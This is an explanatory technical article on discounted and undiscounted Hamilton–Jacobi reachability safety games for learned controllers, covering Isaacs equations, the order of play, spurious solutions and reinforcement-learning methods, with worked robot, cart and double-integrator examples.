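# Discounted reachability games: safety for learned controllers as a zero-sum game, and its undiscounted limit

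## What is a safety game, and why would anyone discount it?

A safety game is a mathematical model of a machine that must avoid a forbidden set of states, even under the worst conditions its designer allows for. It has two players, a controller that steers the machine and an adversary that stands for everything the designer cannot predict. The controller wins if the machine never enters the forbidden set. The adversary has exactly the opposite aim, which makes the game zero-sum. Control engineers study such games under the name Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, after the type of equation that describes their solution. They use them to find the situations from which an aircraft, a car or a robot can still be kept safe.

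A discounted safety game gives less weight to events far in the future. Its answer differs somewhat from that of the undiscounted game. Engineers accept this difference because reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, can solve the discounted game for machines too complicated for the older methods.

### A robot, a wall and the wind

Take a robot that rolls along a straight track towards a wall, in gusty wind. Its state x consists of the two numbers that matter for its future: the distance p to the wall and the speed v towards it. The control u is what the motors do, and they can speed the robot up or slow it down by at most 3 metres per second squared. The disturbance d is the push of the wind, at most 1 metre per second squared in either direction. The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state from these three:

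x' = f(x, u, d),

where x' is the state one time step later. The designer does not know what the wind will do, only how strong it can get. In other problems d stands for errors in the model or for the moves of another vehicle.

The failure set contains the states the system must never enter, which here are all states where the robot is past the surface of the wall. The safety margin g(x) assigns each state x a number that is negative exactly when x is in the failure set. For the robot, we can use the distance itself, so g(x) = p.

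A positive margin now does not guarantee a positive margin later. An action that violates nothing today can still lead to a state from which catastrophe is unavoidable, and *Human-AI Safety* (2024), which applies ideas from control engineering to generative AI, treats this as the fundamental problem of the field. With a full tailwind the robot can slow down by only 3 − 1 = 2 metres per second squared, so it needs v²/4 metres to stop from speed v, or one metre from 2 metres per second. If the wall is only 80 centimetres away, the robot has not touched anything yet, but a strong enough gust will still carry it into the wall. In still air it would stop within 67 centimetres.

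A control policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. The safe set consists of the states from which some policy avoids failure forever against every allowed disturbance. While the robot rolls towards the wall, its safe states are those with p ≥ v²/4. If gusts could push harder than the motors, the safe set would be empty, because the wind could eventually drive the robot into the wall from any distance.

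In *ISAACS*, Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2023) stress the order of the words in this definition. The same control policy has to work against all disturbance policies. A controller that could choose its policy after learning which gusts were coming would have a much easier job, and its success would guarantee much less.

### From yes or no to a number

"Does it ever fail?" has two possible answers, and game theorists call a contest of that sort a game of kind. Hsu and colleagues follow the usual route and turn it into a game of degree, one with a numerical payoff. The reachability payoff is the smallest safety margin met along the whole trajectory:

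J = min over all times t of g(x_t).

The controller maximises J and the disturbance minimises it. The value V(x) is the payoff from state x under best play by both sides. For the approaching robot, V = p − v²/4. If the robot starts 3 metres away at 2 metres per second, its closest approach in the worst wind is 2 metres. If it starts 80 centimetres away at the same speed, the value is −0.2, so it overshoots the surface by 20 centimetres.

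The sign of V is enough to determine the safe set. J is the minimum of g along the trajectory, so it is negative exactly when g is negative at some time, which is when the trajectory is in the failure set. V(x) ≥ 0 therefore holds exactly for the states in the safe set. Changing the scale of g, for example by measuring the distance in feet or taking its square root outside the wall, changes the values but not the safe set.

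A safety filter is a runtime rule that lets a task controller act while safety can be kept and overrides it otherwise. Suppose the robot delivers parcels and its task controller is designed only for speed. The filter checks the value V at every step. If V is at least a small threshold ε, the robot follows the task controller. If V is lower, the filter switches to the best safety action, which here is full braking. Hsu and colleagues set ε slightly above zero to leave room for numerical error and delays. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) reviews the wider family of such rules, and *Human-AI Safety* describes a hypothetical filter inside a conversational assistant, which would amend its own advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

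The payoff in ordinary reinforcement learning is different. As Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, the learner looks for the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards, with later rewards scaled down. A sum suits points in a video game or fuel saved on a journey. In a safety problem it lets good moments pay for a crash. Use the margin as the reward and compare two short trajectories, leaving the scaling aside:

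| Margins along the way | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, −1, 5, 5 | 19 | −1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 1 |

Ranked by the sum, the trajectory through the wall comes out far ahead. Ranked by the minimum, it loses.

An additive payoff can distinguish safe trajectories from unsafe ones. A reward of −1 in the failure set and 0 everywhere else gives a sum that is negative exactly for the trajectories that fail. *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, 2019) is therefore slightly too strong in calling additive payoffs unsuitable for reasoning about safety. But with this reward every safe state scores zero, whether the robot will clear the wall by two metres or by two centimetres, so a learner gets no signal until it crashes. The minimum margin is also negative for trajectories that fail, and it measures how close the safe ones come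 to failure.

### Solving the game on a grid

Dynamic programming is the standard way to compute V. It replaces one long problem with many one-step problems, because the value of a state is the smaller of its own margin and the value of the next state under best play. This condition is called a Bellman equation when there is one decision-maker and an Isaacs equation when there are two opposed players.

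Value iteration applies the one-step rule to every state repeatedly until the values stop changing. Suppose the robot is sliding too fast to stop, through three states with margins 2, 1 and −1. Each state's value starts equal to its margin. After one sweep the values are 1, −1 and −1. After two sweeps they are all −1, so the first state, despite its margin of 2, now has the value of the collision two steps ahead.

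To do this on a computer, engineers lay a grid over the state space and store one number per grid point, so memory limits how many dimensions the method can handle. With 100 points along each axis, two state dimensions need 10,000 numbers, three need a million and six need a trillion. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, reported that users could explore problems of one to three dimensions interactively, while four or five were slow but feasible given enough memory. Bui, Giovanis and colleagues (2022), in *OptimizedDP*, reached six with a program that computes each new grid value directly, without storing large arrays of intermediate results. They put the practical limit at six dimensions for a personal computer with 32 gigabytes of memory.

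Hsu and colleagues, for example, computed a solution on a grid for a small race car with five state dimensions: two for position and one each for speed, heading and steering angle. The solution contained about 91 million numbers, or roughly 39 points per axis, and took up 0.7 gigabytes. Adding a sixth dimension at the same resolution would require about 27 gigabytes, and a seventh more than a terabyte. A drone in flight has twelve dimensions, for position, orientation and the rates at which both change.

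Faster hardware shortens the computation but does not remove its exponential growth. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, wrote a solver for graphics processors that finishes a three-dimensional pursuit problem in 9 milliseconds and a four-dimensional one, with 31 points per axis, in 16 milliseconds. A robot can now recompute its safe set while it moves, whereas earlier methods took minutes or hours to compute each case in advance. But going from 31 to 51 points per axis in four dimensions raises the time to 0.22 seconds, about 13 times as long for a grid less than twice as fine. Weekly and Bayen write of the exponential growth that "we only move the constants", and above four dimensions they recommend splitting the system into smaller parts or learning an approximation.

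### Why discount

Reinforcement learning stores the value in a neural network instead of a table. The network is a function with adjustable parameters, which are tuned on samples from simulation or the real system. The common actor-critic arrangement uses two kinds of network. The critic estimates the value, and the actor chooses the actions. Training adjusts the critic to follow the one-step rule more closely and shifts the actor towards actions with high estimated value.

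A new network starts from roughly random numbers, so it matters whether the one-step rule leads to the right answer from any starting point. It does if the rule is a contraction, an update that shrinks the distance between any two value functions by a fixed factor. A contraction has a single solution, and repeating the update converges to it from any first guess. With a factor of 0.99, two guesses 10 metres apart are at most 9.9 metres apart after one update and less than 4 metres apart after a hundred.

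The one-step rule for the minimum margin is not a contraction, so value iteration is only sure to reach V if it starts from the margin itself, as Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*. Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids this problem by discounting. It multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so later steps have less influence. Each update then shrinks the distance between guesses by a factor of γ. Akametalu and colleagues applied discounting to the minimum, which requires care in deciding what γ should multiply, and proved that the resulting rule is also a contraction. Besides helping with learning, this lets engineers reuse the solution for one system as the first guess for a similar one, which the undiscounted rule does not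 safely allow.

In continuous time, γ = exp(−λΔt), where λ is the discount rate and Δt is the time step. At λ = 0.1 per second, a rate Akametalu and colleagues used in their tests, a time step of 0.1 seconds gives γ ≈ 0.99, and the weight of an event halves about every seven seconds.

Because of discounting, the value V_γ, the solution for a given γ, solves a game in which a collision a minute away hardly counts. It can therefore be positive at a false-safe state, meaning a state that is judged safe even though the disturbance can force failure from it. Moving γ towards one brings the problem closer to the original game but weakens the contraction. At γ = 0.999, the same guaranteed reduction in error takes about ten times as many updates as at 0.99.

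### Where the idea came from

The games predate the learning methods by half a century. Rufus Isaacs, an American mathematician, worked from 1948 to 1954 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute then sponsored by the US Air Force. MacTutor, an online archive of the history of mathematics, quotes his account of how the subject began in its biography *Rufus Philip Isaacs*. RAND staff kept proposing ways for a missile to chase an aircraft, but some evasive manoeuvre defeated each one. Isaacs concluded that nobody could name the best pursuit without also asking for the best evasion. In one game from the first report, *Games of Pursuit* (1951), a driver tries to run down a pedestrian in a large empty parking lot. The pedestrian corresponds to the robot's controller and the driver to the wind. Colleagues found the theory too hard or not rigorous, and a journal rejected the report. Isaacs (1954)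 worked on the definition of such a game in another RAND memorandum, *Differential Games II*. According to Breitner's *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games*, the theory existed only in RAND's internal papers until the book *Differential Games* came out in 1965.

In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues developed this earlier work into a general numerical method. They proved that the pursuer can force a capture within a given time from exactly those states where the solution of a certain differential equation is zero or less, and they released software to compute that solution. In about 1,600 cases drawn from air traffic over northern California and Nevada, the method detected every potential conflict between two aircraft and raised three false alarms.

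The discounted minimum of 2018 made it possible to handle larger systems. A year later, Fisac and colleagues used it inside standard reinforcement learning algorithms to learn safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions, though without an adversary. With ISAACS (released in 2022, published in 2023), Hsu and colleagues reintroduced the adversary by training a control network and a disturbance network against each other. They tested it on the five-dimensional race car because they could still compute the true solution on a grid for comparison. In Ganai and colleagues' 2024 table of main works, learned methods reach 76 and 112 dimensions with random disturbances or none, while the learned game with an adversary reaches five.

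## Why does an adversary replace the Bellman equation with the Isaacs equation?

In the example of the robot sliding towards the wall, there were no choices to make, and the value of each state was the smaller of its own margin and the value of the next state. When two players choose at every step, the rule also includes a maximum over one player's choices and a minimum over the other's, and it matters which player chooses first.

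### Splitting now from later

Take time 0 out of the minimum that defines the reachability payoff:

min over t ≥ 0 of g(x_t) = min{ g(x), min over t ≥ 1 of g(x_t) }.

Neither player can affect g(x), because the machine is already at x. After the first pair of moves, u and d, it is at f(x, u, d), and the players face the same game again from a new starting state. The dynamics do not change with time, and the past matters only through the state it led to. So best play from then on yields V(f(x, u, d)), by the definition of V. The controller picks its first move to make this number large and the disturbance picks its own to make it small:

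V(x) = min{ g(x), max_u min_d V(f(x, u, d)) }.

This is the undiscounted Isaacs equation. Ordinary reinforcement learning also separates the first reward from the sum of the later ones, but it adds the two where this equation takes its outer minimum. Akametalu and colleagues prove a continuous-time version, in which "now" is a short interval. Without discounting, the value under best play is the smaller of the lowest margin within the interval and the value at its end.

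### Fixing one of the players

Suppose the designer ignores the disturbance and sets d = 0. The inner minimum disappears:

V₀(x) = min{ g(x), max_u V₀(f(x, u, 0)) }.

Only the controller still chooses, so this is a Bellman equation.

Random disturbances lead to a Bellman equation too. In domain randomisation, engineers train a controller in simulations whose conditions they draw at random. An average over d then replaces the minimum over d:

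V_r(x) = max_u E_d[ min{ g(x), V_r(f(x, u, d)) } ].

Random disturbances are not chosen to cause failure, so there is again only one decision-maker. (V_r is not exactly the expected smallest margin, because the order of averaging and taking a minimum affects the result.) A controller trained this way handles typical disturbances well. But in the race-car tests of Hsu and colleagues, such controllers quickly became less safe as the bound on an adversarial disturbance grew.

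Now fix the controller instead, at some policy π. From the adversary's side the controller has become part of the machine, and the adversary has a Bellman equation of its own:

V^π(x) = min{ g(x), min_d V^π(f(x, π(x), d)) }.

An ordinary single-agent learning algorithm can therefore learn to attack a fixed controller. Hsu and colleagues begin training their disturbance network this way, against a controller trained without disturbances. In *Zero-Sum Positional Differential Games as a Framework for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Plaksin and Kalev (2024) test a trained agent by freezing it, training adversaries against it with six standard algorithms under various settings, and keeping the agent's worst result.

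The two kinds of Bellman equation bracket the value of the game. Write V_ρ for the best the controller can do against one particular disturbance policy ρ. Then

V^π(x) ≤ V(x) ≤ V_ρ(x)

for every π and ρ. A particular controller can guarantee no more than the best one, and a particular disturbance can do no more damage than the worst one. With d = 0 as the choice of ρ, V₀ is always an optimistic estimate of V. The lower bound is harder to use in practice, because a learned attack may not be the strongest one. A controller that survives it has passed a test, but its true V^π may still be negative.

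### Who moves first

It is tempting to solve the game by letting the players take turns, each solving a Bellman equation against the other's latest policy. A game with a single step shows how this can fail. Each player chooses left or right, and the margin afterwards is −1 if the choices match and +1 if they differ:

| | Disturbance left | Disturbance right |
|---|---|---|
| **Controller left** | −1 | +1 |
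| **Controller right** | +1 | −1 |

If the disturbance last played left, the controller's best reply is right. The disturbance then switches to right, the controller goes back to left, and the cycle repeats forever.

To get a definite answer we have to say who commits first. If the controller does, the disturbance sees the choice and matches it, so max_u min_d gives −1. If the disturbance commits first, the controller picks the other side, and min_d max_u gives +1. The same table describes certain failure or certain safety, depending on the order of play. (Tossing coins would bring the average to 0, but half the runs would still fail.)

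Game theorists call the result of using max-min at every step the lower value and the result of using min-max the upper value. The lower value never exceeds the upper value. For any pair of moves, the worst outcome of the controller's move is at most the outcome of the pair, which is at most the outcome of the controller's best reply to the disturbance's move. This holds for every pair, so it holds when the controller maximizes its worst outcome and the disturbance minimizes the outcome of the controller's best reply.

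In safety analysis, V in the Isaacs equation is the lower value, which gives the disturbance an information advantage because it responds to a move the controller has already made. This advantage is appropriate even when the disturbance, like wind, does not actually react to the controller. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explains that a guarantee has to cover every disturbance that could occur, including the one that happens to be worst for the chosen control.

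### A corridor with two pushes

Put a cart in a corridor with its centre at x = 0 and walls at −1 and 1. Both players push it:

x' = x + u + d, g(x) = 1 − |x|.

The controller can push by up to 0.1 per step in either direction and the disturbance by up to 0.2.

With d = 0 the cart can stay where it is, so its smallest margin is its current one. Therefore V₀(x) = 1 − |x|, and the whole corridor is safe.

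The result reverses when the disturbance plays its best. The controller brings the cart as close to the centre as it can, and the disturbance then pushes it outwards by 0.2. A cart at distance a from the centre ends the step at distance max(a − 0.1, 0) + 0.2. If the cart starts at the centre, the controller's best move is to hold still, and the first push takes the cart to 0.2. Its distance then grows by 0.1 per step, reaching 1.0 after nine steps, where the margin is exactly 0, and 1.1 after ten. The cart therefore fails at step 10, and it fails no later from any other starting point, so no state is safe.

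Value iteration finds the same thing. Starting from the margin itself, the value after k sweeps (for k of at least 1) is

1 − max(|x|, 0.1) − 0.1k.

It drops by 0.1 with every sweep, without limit, so V is minus infinity everywhere. Akametalu and colleagues avoid infinite values by clipping the margin from below at −L, which would make V equal to −L throughout the corridor.

Random pushes would not reveal the problem. If d is spread evenly between −0.2 and 0.2, the pushes average zero, and a controller that always steers for the centre more than offsets their drift. The cart would typically run for millions of steps before touching a wall, so an engineer who tested it only in a randomised simulation could reasonably conclude that the corridor is safe.

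Exchange the two bounds, so that the controller can push by 0.2 and the disturbance by 0.1. The distance after a step is now max(a − 0.2, 0) + 0.1. A cart far from the centre gets 0.1 closer each time, and a cart near the centre never gets further away than 0.1. The smallest margin is therefore

V(x) = 1 − max(|x|, 0.1),

which is zero or more for every x between −1 and 1, and the corridor is safe again. We can check this against the Isaacs equation. At x = 0.5 the margin is 0.5 and the worst next distance is 0.4, where the value is 0.6. The smaller number is 0.5, as the formula requires. At x = 0 the margin is 1, but the disturbance can move the cart to 0.1, where the value is 0.9, so V(0) = 0.9.

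The missing tenth at the centre arises because the controller moves first. If the disturbance had to commit first, the controller could cancel each push exactly, and the upper value would be 1 − |x|. With the original bounds, a start at the centre would still fail under this reversed order, but at step 11 instead of step 10.

The bounds, which the designer assumes, matter far more than the order here. *Human-AI Safety* uses the same equation with a "virtual" human as the adversary of an AI system. The system's designers can set the bound anywhere from every possible human action to a narrower set that excludes reckless behaviour, such as taking an action while aware that it is harmful. A wide bound may leave no safe states, as in the corridor, while the guarantee from a narrow bound no longer holds once somebody acts outside it.

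### When the order stops mattering

If each step in the second corridor lasts Δt seconds, and the pushes shrink with it to at most 2Δt for the controller and Δt for the disturbance, then the lower value is 1 − max(|x|, Δt) and the upper value is 1 − |x|. These differ by at most Δt, or 0.001 for steps of a millisecond. The difference vanishes in the limit of continuous time, so moving first is then no disadvantage.

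Continuous time has no next move, so it needs another way to say who knows what. The standard device is the nonanticipative strategy, a rule δ that turns the controller's whole signal u(·) into a disturbance signal δ[u](·) without looking ahead. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) states the requirement as follows: if two control signals agree up to time t, the disturbance's responses to them must agree up to time t as well. Answering a push of the motors at the same instant satisfies this, while bracing for a turn that the controller will make in two seconds does not. The lower value becomes

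V(x) = min over δ, max over u(·), min over t of g(x_t),

with infimum and supremum in place of minimum and maximum where no best choice exists. The minimum over δ stands on the outside, which looks like the disturbance committing first. But the disturbance commits only to a rule for responding, and its actual pushes depend on what the controller does. The information advantage is still there.

Isaacs's condition tells us when this advantage is worthless. Write the dynamics as dx/dt = F(x, u, d), where F is the velocity of the state. The condition is that for every state x and every vector p,

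max_u min_d p·F(x, u, d) = min_d max_u p·F(x, u, d).

The vector p stands for the gradient of the value, so p·F is the rate at which the value changes. Under the condition, the order in which the players choose within a single instant does not affect that rate. Plaksin and Kalev build on a theorem from differential game theory that a game meeting the condition has equal lower and upper values, given the usual continuity assumptions. Neither player then gains from knowing the other's current action or from remembering how the state was reached.

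Many machines satisfy Isaacs's condition automatically because the control and the disturbance enter their dynamics in separate terms. If F(x, u, d) = F₀(x) + G(x)u + E(x)d, then p·F is a sum in which one term depends on u but not d, and another on d but not u. Each player optimises its own term, so the order of the minimum and maximum doesn't matter. The cart in the corridor and the robot in the wind both have dynamics of this form. *Spectral Koopman-Hopf Formula for Reachability with Adversary* (2026) lists Isaacs's condition as a separate assumption for such dynamics, although it follows from their form.

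When the inputs interact, the condition can fail. Plaksin and Kalev give the example dx/dt = cos(u + d), where both inputs can take any value from −π to π. In this continuous version of the matching game, whoever chooses last can set cos(u + d) to 1 or −1, moving x up or down at full speed. If the game starts at x = 0 and lasts one second, with the final x as the payoff, the lower value is −1 and the upper value is +1, however short the steps.

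### The equation in continuous time

The continuous-time equation follows from the stepwise one. Replace f(x, u, d) with x + Δt F(x, u, d), subtract V(x) from both sides, and divide the part that contains the players' moves by Δt. As Δt shrinks, the change in V over a step becomes its gradient times the velocity:

0 = min{ g(x) − V(x), max_u min_d ∇V(x)·F(x, u, d) }.

This is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs variational inequality. The smaller of its two entries is zero, so neither can be negative and at least one must be zero.

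Since g(x) − V(x) cannot be negative, the value never exceeds the present margin. Later states can lower the smallest margin but cannot raise it. The other entry, the Hamiltonian, is the rate at which the value changes when both sides play their best. It cannot be negative either, so the controller can always keep the value from falling. The closest approach to failure is happening now wherever g(x) − V(x) is zero. Where the Hamiltonian is zero, the closest approach may still lie ahead, and the value stays constant until then.

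The robot in the wind shows both cases. Its distance p shrinks at the rate v, its speed v changes at the rate u + d, and V = p − v²/4 while it approaches the wall. The gradient is 1 in the direction of p and −v/2 in the direction of v, so the value changes at the rate

−v − (v/2)(u + d).

The controller brakes with u = −3 and the wind pushes with d = 1, which gives −v + v = 0. The value stays constant during the best possible braking, even though the margin shrinks. When the robot is rolling away from the wall, v is negative and the robot is now as close to the wall as it will get. Then V = p = g, so the first entry is zero and the second is −v, which is positive.

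If the game ends at a fixed time T, the value also depends on the time t at which play begins, and the equation gains a term:

0 = min{ g(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max_u min_d ∇V·F(x, u, d) }, with V(x, T) = g(x).

At the final time T, the value equals the current margin. It never increases as we move backwards in time, because a longer game gives the disturbance more opportunities to reduce the margin. As T goes to infinity, the value stops depending on t, and the equation reduces to the earlier one.

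A value function may have corners, where it has no gradient. In continuous time, the second corridor has V = 1 − |x|, with a corner at the centre. Mathematicians therefore use viscosity solutions, generalised solutions in which smooth functions that touch the value function from above or below replace it at a corner. Bernhard (2013), in *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games*, credits viscosity solutions with helping to settle several difficulties in defining the value of such games. Bernhard also explains that the Isaacs equation is hard to avoid because the maximum principle, which control engineers use to find one optimal trajectory at a time, has no two-sided version for players who react to the state.

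Random noise in every direction can smooth the corners. Yang, Gim and Kim (2026), in *Solving nonconvex Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equations with PINN-based policy iteration*, use such noise in a method that fixes both players' policies, solves the resulting linear equation, and then updates the policies. They prove that the exact version of this method converges exponentially for games with accumulated costs. Their proof requires a curved trade-off in each player's action, for instance from a cost on large inputs. The corridor has no such cost, so the result doesn't cover it even with noise added.

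The boundary V = 0 also needs more care in continuous time than in the stepwise game. *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) corrects a theorem that earlier work used to infer safety from the sign of the value. It counts g = 0 as failure and shows that a state is then safe exactly when V > 0, provided that the set of velocities the disturbance can produce is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members.

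In one counterexample, a point moves at constant speed towards an obstacle that is itself a single point. The controller can push it sideways with any strength up to 1, but the disturbance must push with exactly −1 or +1. The equation gives the value 0 on the collision course, even though the controller can always dodge. It waits until the disturbance has moved the point slightly to one side, then pushes that way at full strength so that the disturbance cannot bring it back. By switching direction quickly, the disturbance can make the miss arbitrarily narrow, but it cannot cause a hit. Hirsch and colleagues say that practitioners need not worry much about such cases, and a safety filter that intervenes when the value is still slightly above zero avoids them.

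### One function for both orders

Learning algorithms usually store the value of a state together with the moves made there, in what is called a Q-function. For the safety game,

Q(x, u, d) = min{ g(x), V(f(x, u, d)) },

and V(x) = max_u min_d Q(x, u, d). The min-max order has a Q-function of its own, built from the upper value. In the matching game no single function can serve both, which is awkward for a program that wants to train the two players from shared experience.

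Plaksin and Kalev prove that in continuous time Isaacs's condition nearly removes this obstacle. If the condition holds and the value is continuously differentiable, then for any tolerance ε there is a step size below which one Q-function satisfies both the max-min and the min-max equation, with an error of at most εΔt per step on any bounded region. The policies derived from it guarantee each player a result within εT of the true value in a game of length T. If u and d also enter the dynamics and the running reward through separate additive terms, Q splits into one part that depends on u and another that depends on d, so each player can choose its move from its own part.

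The agreement is only approximate, and Plaksin and Kalev show that it cannot always be exact. In their example dx/dt = u + d, each input is −1 or +1, and the payoff is the square of x at the end. Isaacs's condition holds, but with steps of length Δt and a start at x = 0, the lower value is 0 and the upper value is 4Δt². The theorem also assumes that the payoff is a final score plus a running total, so it does not directly cover the smallest margin. It requires a value without corners as well, a condition the corridor would fail.

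To test the idea, Plaksin and Kalev trained neural networks on eight games, including a finite-time version of Isaacs's car-and-pedestrian chase and a simulated running robot in which the adversary controls one joint. Their algorithm trains a single Q-function towards the average of its max-min and min-max updates. Its two variants, one of which splits Q into two parts, gave the best results in all eight games. Training two separate Q-functions generally came next. Giving the second player advance knowledge of the first player's move did worse than using two Q-functions in six games, perhaps because each player then got only half of the 50,000 training steps.

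Two independent learners and the alternating scheme of *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), in which an adversary minimises the discounted sum of rewards that the main agent maximises, were among the weakest methods. Plaksin and Kalev explain that an agent trained this way overfits to one opponent and loses its ability to resist others, which is why the players in the matching game cycle. Plaksin and Kalev's scores come from learned attackers and five training runs per method, so they may overstate an agent's robustness. For games that violate Isaacs's condition, they recommend training two separate Q-functions.

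## Why is the undiscounted equation hard to learn from samples?

The true value of the game satisfies the undiscounted Isaacs equation,

V(x) = min{ g(x), max_u min_d V(f(x, u, d)) },

but so do many other functions. An algorithm that only works towards satisfying the equation can end at any of them.

### Many solutions

If the margin g(x) never falls below −L, the undiscounted equation holds when V equals any constant c ≤ −L everywhere. The next state then has the value c whatever the players do, and the smaller of g(x) and c is c. Akametalu and colleagues use these constant solutions to show that the one-step rule is not a contraction, since a contraction has only one solution.

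The constant solutions belong to a larger family. Capping the true value V at any level c gives another solution, W(x) = min{V(x), c}. If the value of every possible next state is capped at c, the max-min over those states is capped at c too. The right-hand side is then min{g(x), c, max_u min_d V(f(x, u, d))}, which equals W(x). In the corridor where the controller pushes harder than the disturbance, the true value is 1 − max(|x|, 0.1), and every position between the walls is safe. Capping it at c = −0.5 gives a solution that is negative everywhere, which would make every position unsafe.

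The undiscounted equation is hard to learn from samples because it only compares a state with its successors, which can leave the state's value undetermined. If a robot sits switched off 2 metres from the wall, in still air, its next state is the same as its current one. The equation is then V = min{2, V}, which any V up to 2 satisfies.

In continuous time, a low enough constant also solves the variational inequality, because its gradient is zero and so its Hamiltonian is zero. *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* (2023) studies the related problem of finding all states a system can reach from a given starting set, and proves that any positive discount rate makes the solution bounded and unique.

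### The greatest solution

The true value is the greatest of all the solutions, and the proof is short. Let W be any solution, and let the controller always pick the move that attains the maximum for W. Since W(x) ≤ max_u min_d W(f(x, u, d)), every disturbance then leads to a state where W is at least as large as before. W never exceeds the margin either, so at every time t

g(x_t) ≥ W(x_t) ≥ W(x_0).

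The smallest margin along the way is therefore at least W(x_0). The controller can guarantee W(x_0), and V(x_0) is the most it can guarantee, so V(x_0) ≥ W(x_0). (Where no best move exists, the controller can come close enough at each step that the total loss is as small as we like.)

A wrong solution is at most V at every state, so it never labels an unsafe state safe, but it may label every safe state unsafe. A safety filter built on it would override the task controller far too often.

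That reassurance applies only to exact solutions. Suppose a robot is sliding into the wall and its true value is −1 at every step. An approximation that violates the equation by 0.05 at each step can rise by 0.05 with every step back from the collision, so forty steps before the collision it gives +1. The undiscounted equation doesn't limit this build-up. For a contraction with factor γ, Akametalu and colleagues quote a classical bound that the distance to the solution is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest one-step violation. At γ = 0.99, a violation of 0.05 still allows an error of 5.

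Value iteration avoids the wrong solutions if it starts from g. The first sweep can only lower the values, and a lower guess never produces a higher result, so the values never rise in later sweeps. They also stay at or above V, because g is nowhere below V and a sweep leaves V unchanged. Under the usual continuity assumptions their limit is a solution, and since no solution exceeds V, the limit is V. Any other starting guess that is nowhere below V also works, because after one sweep it lies between V and g, and later sweeps keep it between V and the values obtained by starting from g, which converge to V. A guess that is below V somewhere may stay below it.

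### Starting from zero

Akametalu and colleagues tried a starting guess of this kind on a double integrator, a point whose acceleration is the control. The controller could accelerate the point by up to 2 units in either direction and had to keep its position between 0 and 4 and its velocity between −3 and 3. There was no disturbance. They ran value iteration on a grid of 161 by 161 points, starting from zero everywhere. The discounted version, with λ = 0.1, came within 0.000299 of the solution obtained from the usual start, but the undiscounted version failed to converge. They report the failure in a single sentence and give no error figure.

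The capped solutions explain the failure. The first sweep turns zero into min{g, 0}, and each later sweep gives the usual run's result, capped at zero. The values never rise, and the clipped margin bounds them from below, so they converge. But apart from grid error they converge to min{V, 0}, so "failed to converge" most likely means that the run did not reach the true value. For example, a point at rest in the middle of the box can stay there with a margin of 2, but the run gives it a value of 0.

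In theory, the sign of min{V, 0} still separates safe states from unsafe ones. But the function is zero on the whole safe set, so a rounding error can make a safe state's value negative, and a filter with a threshold slightly above zero would intervene everywhere. Starting from −0.5 would be worse, because every state would be classified as unsafe.

A first guess can also be too low because it comes from an older model. In a pursuit game, Akametalu and colleagues let the evader turn faster and reused the old discounted solution as the first guess, which cut the computation from 417 to 309 seconds on the finer grid. The old evader was less agile, so its values were too low for the new one. Without a discount, a first guess like this may never rise to the correct values.

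### Learning from one's own estimates

Temporal-difference learning replaces sweeps over a grid with sampled steps. For a step from x to x', with both players' moves already chosen, the training target is

y = min{ g(x), V_θ(x') },

where V_θ is the network with its current parameters θ. The update moves V_θ(x) part of the way towards y. Since y contains the network's own output, the network trains on its own estimates, a practice known as bootstrapping.

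If the first estimate for the switched-off robot is 5, the target is 2, and the estimate comes down to 2, the correct value. If the first estimate is −0.3, the target is also −0.3, so the error is zero and the estimate never changes. The margin corrects estimates that are too high, but one that is too low stays unchanged when the estimates for the best reachable successors are equally low.

Some of a new network's random estimates will be too low, and even good initial estimates can become too low during training. Updating the network at one state also changes its estimates at similar states, so training on a state where the robot is about to crash can lower the values of safe states nearby. Once a group of safe states has low values, each can supply the low target for the next. Later updates elsewhere may raise these values again, but the equation doesn't require it. *λ-Reachability* (2026),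 a paper on humanoid robot safety, therefore considers the undiscounted equation unsuitable as a direct source of learning targets.

When the aim is to reach a target, the Bellman equation also has wrong solutions, but they are too optimistic rather than too pessimistic as in the safety game. *Exact Model-Free Policy Iteration for Co-safe LTL Planning* (Xuan and Wang, 2026) studies the greatest probability of ever reaching the target, which is the least solution of this equation. In the paper's example, one action waits in place and the other reaches the target with probability 1/2 and a dead end otherwise. The equation allows any value of at least 1/2 for waiting, so a learner whose estimate for waiting starts at 0.9 can keep waiting forever.

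Xuan and Wang repair this by fixing some values in advance. For each policy, they first learn a discounted value and use it only to find the states from which the policy can never reach the target. They hold those states at zero and learn the rest without a discount. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (2024) proves a similar result for tasks written in temporal logic. The equation has a single solution if γ < 1, or if the value is set to zero in every group of states where the task fails and the system cannot leave. Xuan and Wang's proof that their method finds an optimal policy assumes a finite table of states and a simulator that visits the relevant states repeatedly. The discounted stage also needs a threshold below the smallest positive value, and at γ = 0.99, a target 500 steps away has a discounted value of only about 0.007.

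### A finite horizon

Another way to remove the wrong solutions is to end the game after K steps:

V(x, k) = min{ g(x), max_u min_d V(f(x, u, d), k + 1) }, with V(x, K) = g(x).

The values at step K are given, those at K − 1 follow from them, and so on back to the start. No value depends on itself, so there is only one solution.

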